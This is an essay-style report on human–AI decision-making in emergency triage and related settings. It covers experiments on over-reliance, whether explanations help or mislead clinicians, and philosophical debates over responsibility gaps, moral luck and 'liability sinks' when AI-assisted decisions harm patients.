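1. Before seeing any advice, the recruiter thinks the candidate is good with probability $p$.
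2. The AI gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and bad ones low, and the AI's precision, $a$, determines how strongly. At $a = 1$ the score is worthless, and as $a$ grows it approaches certainty.
3. She uses the score to update the probability:

$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{s^{a-1}\,p}{s^{a-1}\,p + (1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

4. She can then go with the more likely answer, or she can check the candidate herself. A check has a cost, $C$, measured against a value of 1 for a correct decision, and it always reveals the truth. She therefore checks only when the probability lies between $C$ and $1 - C$.

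A more precise AI pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, so the decision-maker checks less often. Each decision she doesn't check carries a small risk of error, which a check would have removed. The table shows this for a case where half the candidates are good and $C$ is 0.1.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Decisions left unchecked | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 0% | 0% |
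| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.2% |

Final decisions get worse when the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. They improve again at 99%, but remain worse than with a worthless AI, which forces the decision-maker to check every patient.

The table doesn't account for the effort of checking. With the 85% system, the recruiter makes 31 fewer checks and about 0.6 more errors per 100 decisions, or about 50 fewer checks for each additional error. Her employer is worse off with the better system only if it considers an error more than about 50 times as bad as a check. An emergency department might well consider a missed emergency that much worse than a check. But checks at a triage desk take time that other patients need, so a department could also benefit from fewer checks.

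The model also assumes, for simplicity, that checks never fail, though Dell'Acqua expects the same tension without this assumption. If checks never fail, algorithm aversion can only improve decisions, because distrust leads to more checking. But real clinicians who trust their own view too much can overrule a correct recommendation, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did.

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey that included people's mathematics scores, so he knew the right answers. One randomly assigned group worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew its accuracy from their instructions. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the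 other 32 counted. His analysis covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

As the model predicts, recruiters with the weaker AI took longer and followed it less. There is little evidence that they also made better decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p about 0.5). The gap was larger on a measure that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, but it was still only borderline significant (p about 0.05).

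Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate could have scored about 85% by accepting all its recommendations, but they overruled it for about a quarter of the candidates and scored 74%. Most of the lost accuracy came from overruling an AI that was usually right, although the paper's title suggests that the recruiters paid too little attention. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong overruled it 15% of the time. Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with the two better AIs and better with the weakest, apparently because they relied more on their own judgment.

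### Why rare errors are harder to catch

High accuracy also makes it harder for even an attentive nurse to tell when a system is wrong. Suppose she notices something that is ten times as common when a recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If the system is wrong for one patient in four, the odds of an error rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or a probability of 77%. If it is wrong for one patient in a hundred, they rise from 1:99 to only 10:99, or about 9%. The same observation should make her distrust the first system's recommendation, but the second system's is probably still right.

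The nurse may still have reason to overrule the second system. If the possible error is a missed emergency, the 9% chance that the system is wrong is above the 4.8% threshold in the earlier example. But about ten in eleven such overrulings would be unnecessary, and a nurse who keeps count of them will probably stop overruling the system.

A nurse using an accurate system also gets little practice at catching errors. At a 1% error rate, a nurse who sees 50 patients a shift gets one wrong recommendation every two shifts on average, and she may never learn which one it was. The intensive-care physicians at Imperial College caught most unsafe recommendations, but a third of the advice they saw was unsafe, so their success is weak evidence of how well they would catch an error after a month without one.

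### Combinations that fall short of their better half

The recruiters' results fit a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone but did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more promise. Combining the two tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate.

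That last result is awkward for triage. If systems keep improving, more departments will have an AI that is better than the average nurse, and human overrides have usually made things worse in those conditions. But the result is an average over many tasks and may not hold for triage. Participants in such experiments often see only what the AI sees, whereas a triage nurse also sees the patient.

Later work is broadly consistent with the average. The New York nurses' votes did not improve the admission model, and the radiologists in the X-ray experiment gained nothing on average from the AI because they combined its estimates badly with their own. Transparency is supposed to help people combine the two better.

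### What a system can show

"Transparency" covers several things that a nurse would use differently. Suppose again that a system recommends level 3 for a patient whose skin is grey and clammy.

- Reasons for the recommendation: the screen lists what raised or lowered the predicted risk, such as a normal oxygen saturation. She can check whether these facts are correct and whether they cover what worries her.
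- Confidence: the screen gives a 2% risk of critical illness. She can combine this with what she sees, which a bare "3" does not let her do.
- Known limits: the training material explains that the software receives no information about skin colour, or that it underestimates risk in some group of patients. This tells her which of her own observations are new.
- Evidence without a recommendation: the screen brings together the vital signs and marks the abnormal ones, and she chooses the level herself.

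Knowing a system's limits should help a clinician most with the broken-leg problem, because she then knows what the system could not have taken into account. The reasons given for a particular output can also expose a mistake. In the asthma scenarios, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, and then explained it away. A clinician who read that explanation could have caught the error, though a worried patient probably could not.

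Confidence is useful only if it is accurate, and a system's limits must be stable for users to learn them. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' scenarios, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the text contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Users could not have guessed from using the tool that a normal blood count would remove the banner.

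### When an explanation persuades

Experiments on explanations have mostly tested whether they help people tell right advice from wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 written cases each, or 3,855 decisions in all. In each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right in about 73% of cases. Some students, chosen at random, also saw clinical reasons for the advice, for example that appendicitis would fit the pain in the lower right abdomen. The study measured accuracy as the percentage the student finally gave to the correct diagnosis.

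According to the abstract, explanations led to a gain of 4.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.6 points when it was wrong, but the main results table shows larger effects.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Difference in points | +6.3 | −4.9 |

The figures in the table and the abstract cannot both be right. Khanna and colleagues report an overall gain of 3.2 points, which roughly matches the table, but the figures in the abstract would give a gain of only about 1.9.

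Most of the harm from wrong AI advice occurred even without an explanation. Students whose first diagnosis was right initially gave it a likelihood of 79.9%. This fell to 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation and 21.3% after wrong advice with one. For students who started with the wrong diagnosis and then saw correct advice, adding an explanation raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%.

The reason seems to be that explanations made all advice more persuasive, whether right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' revisions. Explanations raised this implied accuracy from 84% to 88% when the advice was right and from 76% to 79% when it was wrong. The second figure would have fallen if explanations had helped students spot bad advice. Even with explanations, students put an average of about 71% of their points on the correct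 diagnosis, slightly less than the 73% they would have scored by putting all their points on the AI's diagnosis every time.

The experiment also varied how the AI expressed its confidence, showing some students a single diagnosis and others probabilities for several. When the advice was wrong and came without explanations, diagnostic accuracy was 18.2% among students who saw probabilities, compared with 10.4% among those who saw a single diagnosis. When the advice was right, students who saw probabilities were slightly less accurate (85.7% compared with 89.0%). Adding explanations to the probabilities lowered accuracy under wrong advice to 11.6%, little better than with a single unexplained diagnosis.

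### The break-even accuracy

If explanations help when a system is right and hurt when it is wrong, they are worth showing only if it is right often enough. Let $g$ be the gain when the advice is right and $h$ the loss when it is wrong. Gains and losses cancel out when the system's accuracy is

$$a^* = \frac{h}{g + h}$$

The figures in the abstract give 4.6/8.9, or about 52%, and those in the table give 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. On either result, a system that is right 73% of the time should explain its recommendations.

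The calculation gives equal weight to a point gained and a point lost, which is rarely right in triage. Suppose a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless upgrade. If explanations mainly help nurses avoid needless upgrades when the system is right, but lead them to miss emergencies when it is wrong, each point lost counts 20 times as much as each point gained. The break-even accuracy then rises from 52% to about 96%. If explanations instead help nurses catch emergencies when the system is right, but lead to needless upgrades when it is wrong, the break-even accuracy falls to about 5%. A department therefore has to know which kind of mistake its system makes and which kind the explanations encourage.

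The gain and the loss would also vary between systems. Both come from students working on written cases with a single language model that gave fluent reasons in prose. A chart of Shapley values might persuade a busy nurse less, and both effects would then shrink. If a system was right 95% of the time, she might already defer so often that reasons added little. A system's accuracy can also change when it moves to a hospital with different patients or less complete records. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models were more robust to such changes than conventional machine learning, but a department would still need to measure accuracy on its own patients.

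Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, which they estimate would be worth 25 to 40% more than always showing them. This would work if the AI were usually right when confident. But its confident errors would still come with persuasive explanations, and nurses might come to assume that the system must be right whenever it gives one.

### Do explanations help people to spot errors?

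Cardiologists have shown a similar weakness, known as the "white-box paradox", in which an explanation can mislead users by making a system seem understandable. The evidence is less clear than the name suggests. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to read 20 electrocardiograms with what they believed was an AI. Its diagnoses were right 70% of the time. A cardiologist had written the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant.

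Explanations that readers rated more highly were associated with more changes of diagnosis. The association was significant for changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one but not for changes from right to wrong, so the experiment does not establish that highly rated explanations also lead readers into error. Readers did not rate the correct explanations significantly higher than the faulty ones. With only 20 cases, the experiment could have missed a real difference, but readers clearly had no strong ability to tell the two apart.

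Another study, often cited as evidence that explanations do harm, found that a biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy whether or not it gave explanations. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 clinicians diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure. Compared with working unaided, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the biased AI gave no explanations and by 9.1 points when it did. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop, which reflects the biased AI and its explanations together. The explanations failed to reveal the bias, but they did not add to the harm.

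*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, so part of the gain may have come from the explanations being more persuasive. The paper also cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

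Explanations can also change which recommendations people overrule without making people's decisions more accurate. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict someone's occupation from a short biography with the help of an AI that highlighted the words behind its prediction. Participants overruled predictions that fitted a stereotype more often when the highlighted words were about gender, and let stereotyped errors stand more often when the words seemed relevant to the job. Neither kind of explanation helped them distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

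The same could happen with the stigmatizing labels in hospital records. A nurse who read "frequent visitor" among the reasons for a low priority might object at once. If the screen listed only normal vital signs, she might accept the priority, even though the software would have assigned a higher one without the label. Her reaction would depend on which reasons the software displayed and would be a poor guide to whether the patient was in danger.

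### Evidence without a recommendation

If people find reasons persuasive whether or not the advice is right, a designer could drop the advice and show only organized evidence. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this in a setting close to triage. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six US health systems each worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children under time pressure, deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support for some cases, an AI summary of the patient's information for others, and the summary plus a recommendation for the rest. The researchers simulated the AI and made some of its recommendations wrong.

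In an experiment with 35 participants, people were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone brought no significant improvement. The two kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other, so the results don't establish that the recommendation made the difference, though the experiment may have been too small to separate them. Neither kind of support slowed decisions.

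The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, so they often used it as a check. A triage tool that shows its recommended triage level first might have a different effect. Some providers liked having something to test their decision against, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them. The experiment varied what the AI showed but not how accurate it was, so it did not test whether recommendations would still help if they were wrong more often.

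A summary without a recommendation also influences the nurse. If the software highlights a normal blood pressure and leaves the dialysis catheter on another page, it steers her judgment. She would find this harder to notice than a wrong triage level, and she would have no recommendation to overrule.

### What the public would trade

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom to weigh the accuracy of AI systems against how easily they could be explained. Each jury had 18 people and deliberated for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios but valued explanations at least as much in the two others. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the effect of the decisions on people's lives and to more efficient services, while others thought explanations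 would help people find and correct bias.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) found across seven studies that people wanted AI decisions to be understandable, especially when the stakes were high and resources were scarce, as they are in triage. But when people had to choose between an understandable system and a more accurate one, those same conditions made them favour accuracy.

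These preferences are closer to London's position, that good evidence of accuracy can justify using an opaque system, than to Funer's demand for reasons. But the jurors weighed the accuracy of the system, not of the decisions people make with it. The recruiters who used an AI that was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time, so a patient who prefers the more accurate system will not necessarily get the more accurate decision.

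## The accountability puzzle

When a decision made with an algorithm's help harms a patient, people who ask who is responsible can mean at least four things. Suppose a nurse accepts the algorithm's recommendation of triage level 3 and the patient collapses in the waiting room.

- Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the collapse. The nurse's entry did, and so did the recommendation, the shortage of beds and perhaps an oxygen reading that a colleague mistyped.
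- Moral responsibility means being a fit target of praise or blame. A nurse whose monitor showed a false reading may have helped cause the harm without deserving any blame for it.
- Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear consequences for it. It needs somebody to explain to, such as a review board that can question the nurse and pass judgment. She may owe the board an explanation even though she did nothing wrong.
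- Legal liability is the obligation in law to compensate for harm or to face a penalty. A hospital can owe damages for an employee's mistake that none of its managers could have prevented.

All four concern harm that has already happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm in advance. A manager has this duty if her job includes testing a triage tool on the hospital's own patients before nurses use it. An inquiry limited to who handled the patient last will probably overlook her.

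### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally held that a person can be blamed for an action only if she had control over it and knew what she was doing. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues trace these two conditions back to Aristotle in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) uses a version in which the person must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

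Both conditions come in degrees. A nurse who may move only one level from the recommendation has less control than one who can enter any level. Ignorance excuses a nurse only if she could not reasonably have known better, so a nurse who never looked at the patient is not excused for missing his colour. Software does not meet these conditions in the way a person does, and few people think it makes sense to blame it, so any blame has to go to people or institutions.

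### Two nurses with the same evidence

Fiona and Olga are hypothetical nurses in the same department. On different evenings, each sees a patient who looks short of breath and whom the software has placed at level 3. As in the earlier example, about 3% of such patients are critically ill, which is below the 4.8% threshold for an upgrade. Neither nurse notices anything else.

Fiona follows the recommendation. Her patient is one of the 3%, and he collapses in the waiting room with a blood clot in his lung. Olga feels uneasy, overrules the recommendation and enters level 2. Her patient has mild bronchitis, so level 3 was correct. He gets the last monitored bed, so a woman having a heart attack waits 40 minutes longer and suffers lasting damage.

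Four plausible premises bear on what to think of them:

1. Blame should depend on what a person could have known when she acted.
2. Neither nurse could tell whether the recommendation in front of her was right or wrong.
3. Following the more accurate source is reasonable.
4. Whoever has the final say answers for the result.

Fiona could not have known that this recommendation was wrong, and following it was reasonable, so on the first three premises she deserves no blame. But she had the final say, so by the last premise she answers for the collapse. If answering for it means taking the blame, the premises together imply both that she deserves blame for a reasonable choice and that she deserves none.

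The table adds two colleagues who made the same choices as Fiona and Olga but had different luck.

| Nurse's choice | Recommendation | What happened | Judged by what she knew | Judged by the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Right | No harm | Reasonable | No blame |
| Follows (Fiona) | Wrong | Patient collapses | Reasonable | Blame |
| Overrules (Olga) | Right | Another patient is harmed | Debatable | Blame |
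| Overrules | Wrong | Patient gets help in time | Debatable | Praise |

If we judge by results, the last nurse earns praise for doing the same thing Olga did. In practice Olga might escape blame too, because nobody is likely to connect the woman's wait with the man in the monitored bed. A department that judged its nurses by visible results would therefore teach them to upgrade almost every patient.

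### Testing the premises

The idea that blame should depend on what a person could have known runs into the problem of moral luck, which the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised in the 1970s. If 100 nurses did what Fiona did, about three would leave a critically ill patient in the waiting room. All 100 would have made the same choice on the same evidence, yet many people feel that those three would have more to answer for than the other 97.

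Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Agent-regret seems a good description of what Fiona might feel, and it may lead her to apologise to the family and help find out what happened. She need not be at fault for any of this, so the feeling that results matter does not refute the premise.

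Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome is no evidence of how good the decision was. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey named it in 1988, after finding that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient died. Whether this is always a mistake depends partly on moral luck, that is, on whether results beyond a person's control can change what they deserve.

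A bad outcome can also be evidence of carelessness. Suppose one nurse in 20 is careless, and careless nurses leave twice as many critically ill patients at level 3 as careful ones do. If a patient left at level 3 collapses, the probability that the nurse was careless rises from 5% to about 9.5%. That is a reason to look into how she made the decision, but she is still about ten times as likely to have been careful. Reviewers who know about the collapse will find this hard to keep in mind, since the breathlessness now looks like an obvious warning, so they should remember the 97 breathless patients who were not critically ill.

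The premise that neither nurse could tell a right recommendation from a wrong one is true of only some errors. A nurse can notice a mistyped oxygen reading, or a sign that she knows the software does not receive. Ammeling and colleagues worry that opaque systems make it harder for physicians to spot faulty outputs, so the premise will be true more often with some tools than with others. Even Fiona, if her training covered the tool's track record, knew that it would be wrong about a few patients like this one, though not which ones. Clinicians accept such risks every day, and a bad result alone does not make them wrong to do so.

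For the reasons given earlier, it is reasonable for the nurse to follow the more accurate source unless she has evidence the system lacks. The system also has to be more accurate for patients like the one she is treating. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, imagine a physician who does not know that a diabetes tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If nobody told her, it may still be reasonable for her to follow the tool, and the fault lies with whoever should have told her.

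But this premise does not make Olga's choice unreasonable. A thoughtful person could believe that a missed emergency is bad enough to justify upgrading every breathless patient. If Olga made a mistake, it was to act on her own view of the harms when the department should have had a shared one.

The weakest premise is that whoever has the final say answers for the result. "Answers for" can mean explaining a decision or taking the blame for it. It is fair to ask Fiona for an explanation, because nobody else knows what she saw. But having the final say only means that she acted last, and a person can do that with little control over the result. Ammeling and colleagues describe the usual view that the physician remains in control and bears the entire moral responsibility for a diagnosis, but they add "or so it seems". They argue that a careful physician who relies on such a system is not responsible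 for the data behind it or for how its makers developed it.

If the premise requires only an explanation, the contradiction disappears. Fiona explains what she did, the board finds it reasonable, and nobody blames her. In practice, hospitals do not always separate explanation from blame. A nurse who has to explain herself at a disciplinary hearing, with her job at stake, will feel blamed whatever the board decides.

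### Changing the case

Suppose Fiona's patient also had grey, clammy skin, and she saw it but entered level 3 because the screen showed a 3. In this case she had good reason to think the recommendation was wrong, so she deserves blame, and she would deserve just as much if he had turned out to be well. The designers may deserve some too if they could have foreseen that showing the level first would sway nurses. Their blame does not have to reduce hers, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided.

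Suppose she had only thirty seconds. She could still see the colour of his skin, so the lack of time hardly excuses ignoring it. But she could not have repeated his blood pressure or read a long medical record, and an inquiry should ask who left her so little time. Lawton and colleagues give a more extreme case from driving. In many collisions involving Teslas, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to take over safely. Thirty seconds is much longer, but a nurse who has to make many such decisions in a row may have little more than formal control.

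In another version, a hospital committee set the threshold too high. It chose the 10% cut-off from the earlier example, although the hospital's own view of the harms supported 5%. The software therefore puts a man with an 8% risk at level 3. If the screen shows only the 3, Fiona cannot know that his risk is above the threshold the hospital should have used. The committee had the figures and the time to think about them. If it weighed them carefully, it may have made an honest mistake, but it deserves blame if it never asked what would happen to patients with risks between 5% and 10%. If the department sees 2,000 such patients a year and the risk estimates are accurate, at least 100 of them will be critically ill, which is far more than one tired nurse is likely to miss.

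Finally, suppose the software underestimates risk in patients who take beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, and its maker found this out months ago but told nobody. The company is clearly to blame, because it had knowledge and control that Fiona lacked to any useful degree. If the company had warned the hospital and a manager had left the message unread, much of the blame would move to the hospital. If the warning had reached Fiona's screen, she would have to explain why she ignored it.

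### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Matthias started the modern debate by asking what happens when nobody meets the conditions for blame. Traditionally, he argues, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. The operator has control because the manual describes what the machine will do. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning while in use. In one of his examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concludes that nobody in such cases has enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls the result a responsibility gap.

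Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung-cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. In a footnote, he considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he dismisses this because the machine is meant for places without experts. A triage desk staffed by a nurse is different because the nurse is such an expert. But Matthias also thinks that nobody can supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over its operator, and a triage tool trained on many thousands of past visits has that advantage over the nurse. When the nurse could not have detected an error, her presence does not close the responsibility gap.

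A hospital that adopts a tool knowing that it will miss some patients can still answer for accepting that risk, and it owes those patients a justification. Matthias thinks statistics don't help in assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run well does not guarantee that a particular one will. But he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. He later put more weight on companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

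Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that gaps in blame are older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies have long caused harm through the small contributions of many people, none of whom was clearly at fault. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still take the gap seriously because people who can easily avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm, victims may go without compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

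Others are willing to accept a gap. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to a bridge that collapses although everybody took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is to blame for such a collapse, and they think it can do the same for harm caused by AI, provided the AI keeps risks to everyone as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while the standards for AI are still disputed. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some gaps are an advantage of autonomous machines. Choosing who waits when every bed is full looks like a tragic choice, and a nurse might be glad to share the burden. But the patient who waited would still want an explanation, which a machine's involvement does not provide.

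In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a dynamic, flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of technology. People do adapt in this way, and hospitals hold staff accountable for using many devices whose workings few of them understand. The danger is that, with such a flexible process, people can nearly always find someone to hold responsible, including someone who had little control.

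### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes accidents in which a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's account of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, resembles Olga's case because the operators overrode a working safety system. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, so emergency pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. A journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators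 had left it alone. Elish replies that designers had left out the gauge and managers had put up with a faulty filter for weeks, so the operators decided with bad information in a badly run plant.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At very steep angles the stall warning stopped, and it started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action set off the alarm. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

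A nurse who overrules a triage system is similarly exposed to blame. The record will show that she changed the triage level, but probably not who chose the threshold or who decided not to display the risk on the screen.

But operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer's software. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public heard about the problem only after months of inquiry had established the cause. Elish's comparison suggests that a nurse is most at risk of being blamed when she could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

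A critic could say that using the term assumes, without proof, that the blame is misplaced. Newspapers may blame an operator too much, but showing this requires knowing how much blame the operator deserved, and Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. If Fiona had ignored the man's grey skin, blaming her would not be a misattribution just because she was the nearest human.

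Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medicine and to the law. They write that a clinician can become a "liability sink" for the consequences of an AI's recommendation, as a heat sink draws heat out of a machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" under competing interests. The paper criticises the common design in which the clinician must either accept a recommendation or replace it with her own decision. She has little influence over how the system reaches its output, yet guidance from NHS England requires a professional to make the final decision.

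Even when an employer pays the damages, its liability usually rests on a finding that the clinician was at fault. Clinicians involved in an error can develop depression or anxiety, and may even die by suicide. Many recover partly by learning from what happened, which is difficult when nobody can explain the algorithm's recommendation. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that if clinicians bear the liability, software companies have no incentive to improve their products beyond what makes them profitable.

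Some clinicians expect trouble whether they follow an algorithm or overrule it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one participant said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the system.

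The incentive argument applies to clinicians too. If a nurse could never be liable for following a recommendation, she would have less reason to check it. Lawton and colleagues do not propose to free clinicians of liability. They would prefer systems that predict the effects of each option without recommending one, because clinicians should be more comfortable answering for decisions they understand. They may well be right about that, but predictions can be wrong too, and a nurse misled by one would have even more trouble showing that the software had influenced her.

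### Tracing harm through the organisation

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent gaps by design. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, outcomes must always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

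The hospital with the 10% threshold fails on tracking because its software no longer reflects what the hospital believes about the harms. It could pass on tracing if the minutes show who chose the figure and why. An advantage of this approach is that it can be applied before anybody is hurt. It also does not assume that the person at the keyboard is the one in control.

It is harder to say whose reasons the system should track. The nurse may care most about the patient in front of her, the manager about the queue, and the patient about not being sent home too soon. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in existing accounts of such control and tries to resolve it so that designers can apply the concept. Tracing also has a weakness, since a hospital could claim to satisfy it by recording the name of the nurse who clicked "accept". Unless the nurse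 understood the system and could have changed the outcome, tracing harm to her only makes her another crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure.

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that the employees who use a system usually had no say in whether to introduce it. Managers expect them to decide faster while checking recommendations they may only partly understand, and hold them responsible for the results. They warn of a "responsibility vacuum" in such organisations. To prevent one, they wrote guidelines and built a tool called Vera, which helps an employer and its staff map who is responsible for what when they introduce a system.

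For a triage tool, a map of responsibilities might assign the threshold to the medical director, the accuracy of the data feed to the IT department, and the examination of the patient to the nurse. Each would then know what they answer for. Adensamer and colleagues hold that a person needs the skills and knowledge to question a system before anyone can attribute responsibility to them, so the hospital would also have to train the nurse.

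A map of responsibilities drawn up in advance will not cover every failure. Fiona's patient might collapse because the threshold was slightly high, the data feed slightly late and the look at him slightly hurried, and then everyone on the map could blame someone else. Holding the whole hospital accountable avoids this, and the hospital can afford to pay and can change the tool. But if the hospital is always the one held accountable, individual managers may take no more care than before.

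### Judging how the decision was made

To keep luck out of its verdict, a board could judge how Fiona made her decision and ignore the outcome. It would ask whether she looked at the patient, checked the entries, used what she knew about the tool's limits and planned to reassess him. Reviewers could read her case alongside others that ended well, without being told what happened to him. They could ask similar questions of the people who bought the tool and set its threshold.

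This would treat Fiona and her luckier colleague alike, but it depends on good records. A nurse with thirty seconds writes down very little, and her memory may mislead her later, as it misled the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared. If reviewers count a written reason as evidence of care, nurses will also learn to write reasons, and some will spend less time looking at patients.

The man with the blood clot also needs help, even if everybody acted well. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Lawton and colleagues report that Smith and Fotheringham proposed an insurance scheme to pool the risk between clinicians and software developers. Under such arrangements, a patient could receive money without first proving that a nurse was to blame.

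A hospital should still consider outcomes. If three in every 100 patients like Fiona's turn out to be critically ill, the tool is performing as expected, and the hospital can learn little about Fiona from her case. If ten in the next 100 do, chance is a poor explanation, and the fault is most likely in the software, the threshold or the data.

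## Whom people blame in experiments

Fiona followed a wrong recommendation and Olga overruled a correct one, and each time a patient suffered. Experiments study whom jurors, patients and the public would blame; whether either nurse deserves blame is a separate, ethical question. People's reactions matter even when they are unfair, because clinicians may change what they do to avoid blame. Most of the experiments described here concern a physician who chooses a drug dose or reads a scan, and none involves a triage nurse, so applying their results to triage is an extrapolation.

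### The vignette method

Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions of imagined cases. Each participant reads one of several versions, chosen at random, that differ in only one or two details, such as whether the physician followed the AI. If people who read one version blame the physician more, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the difference in wording must be the cause. Causes are harder to isolate in real lawsuits, because they differ in many ways at once and there are very few of them so far. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article, according to which NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

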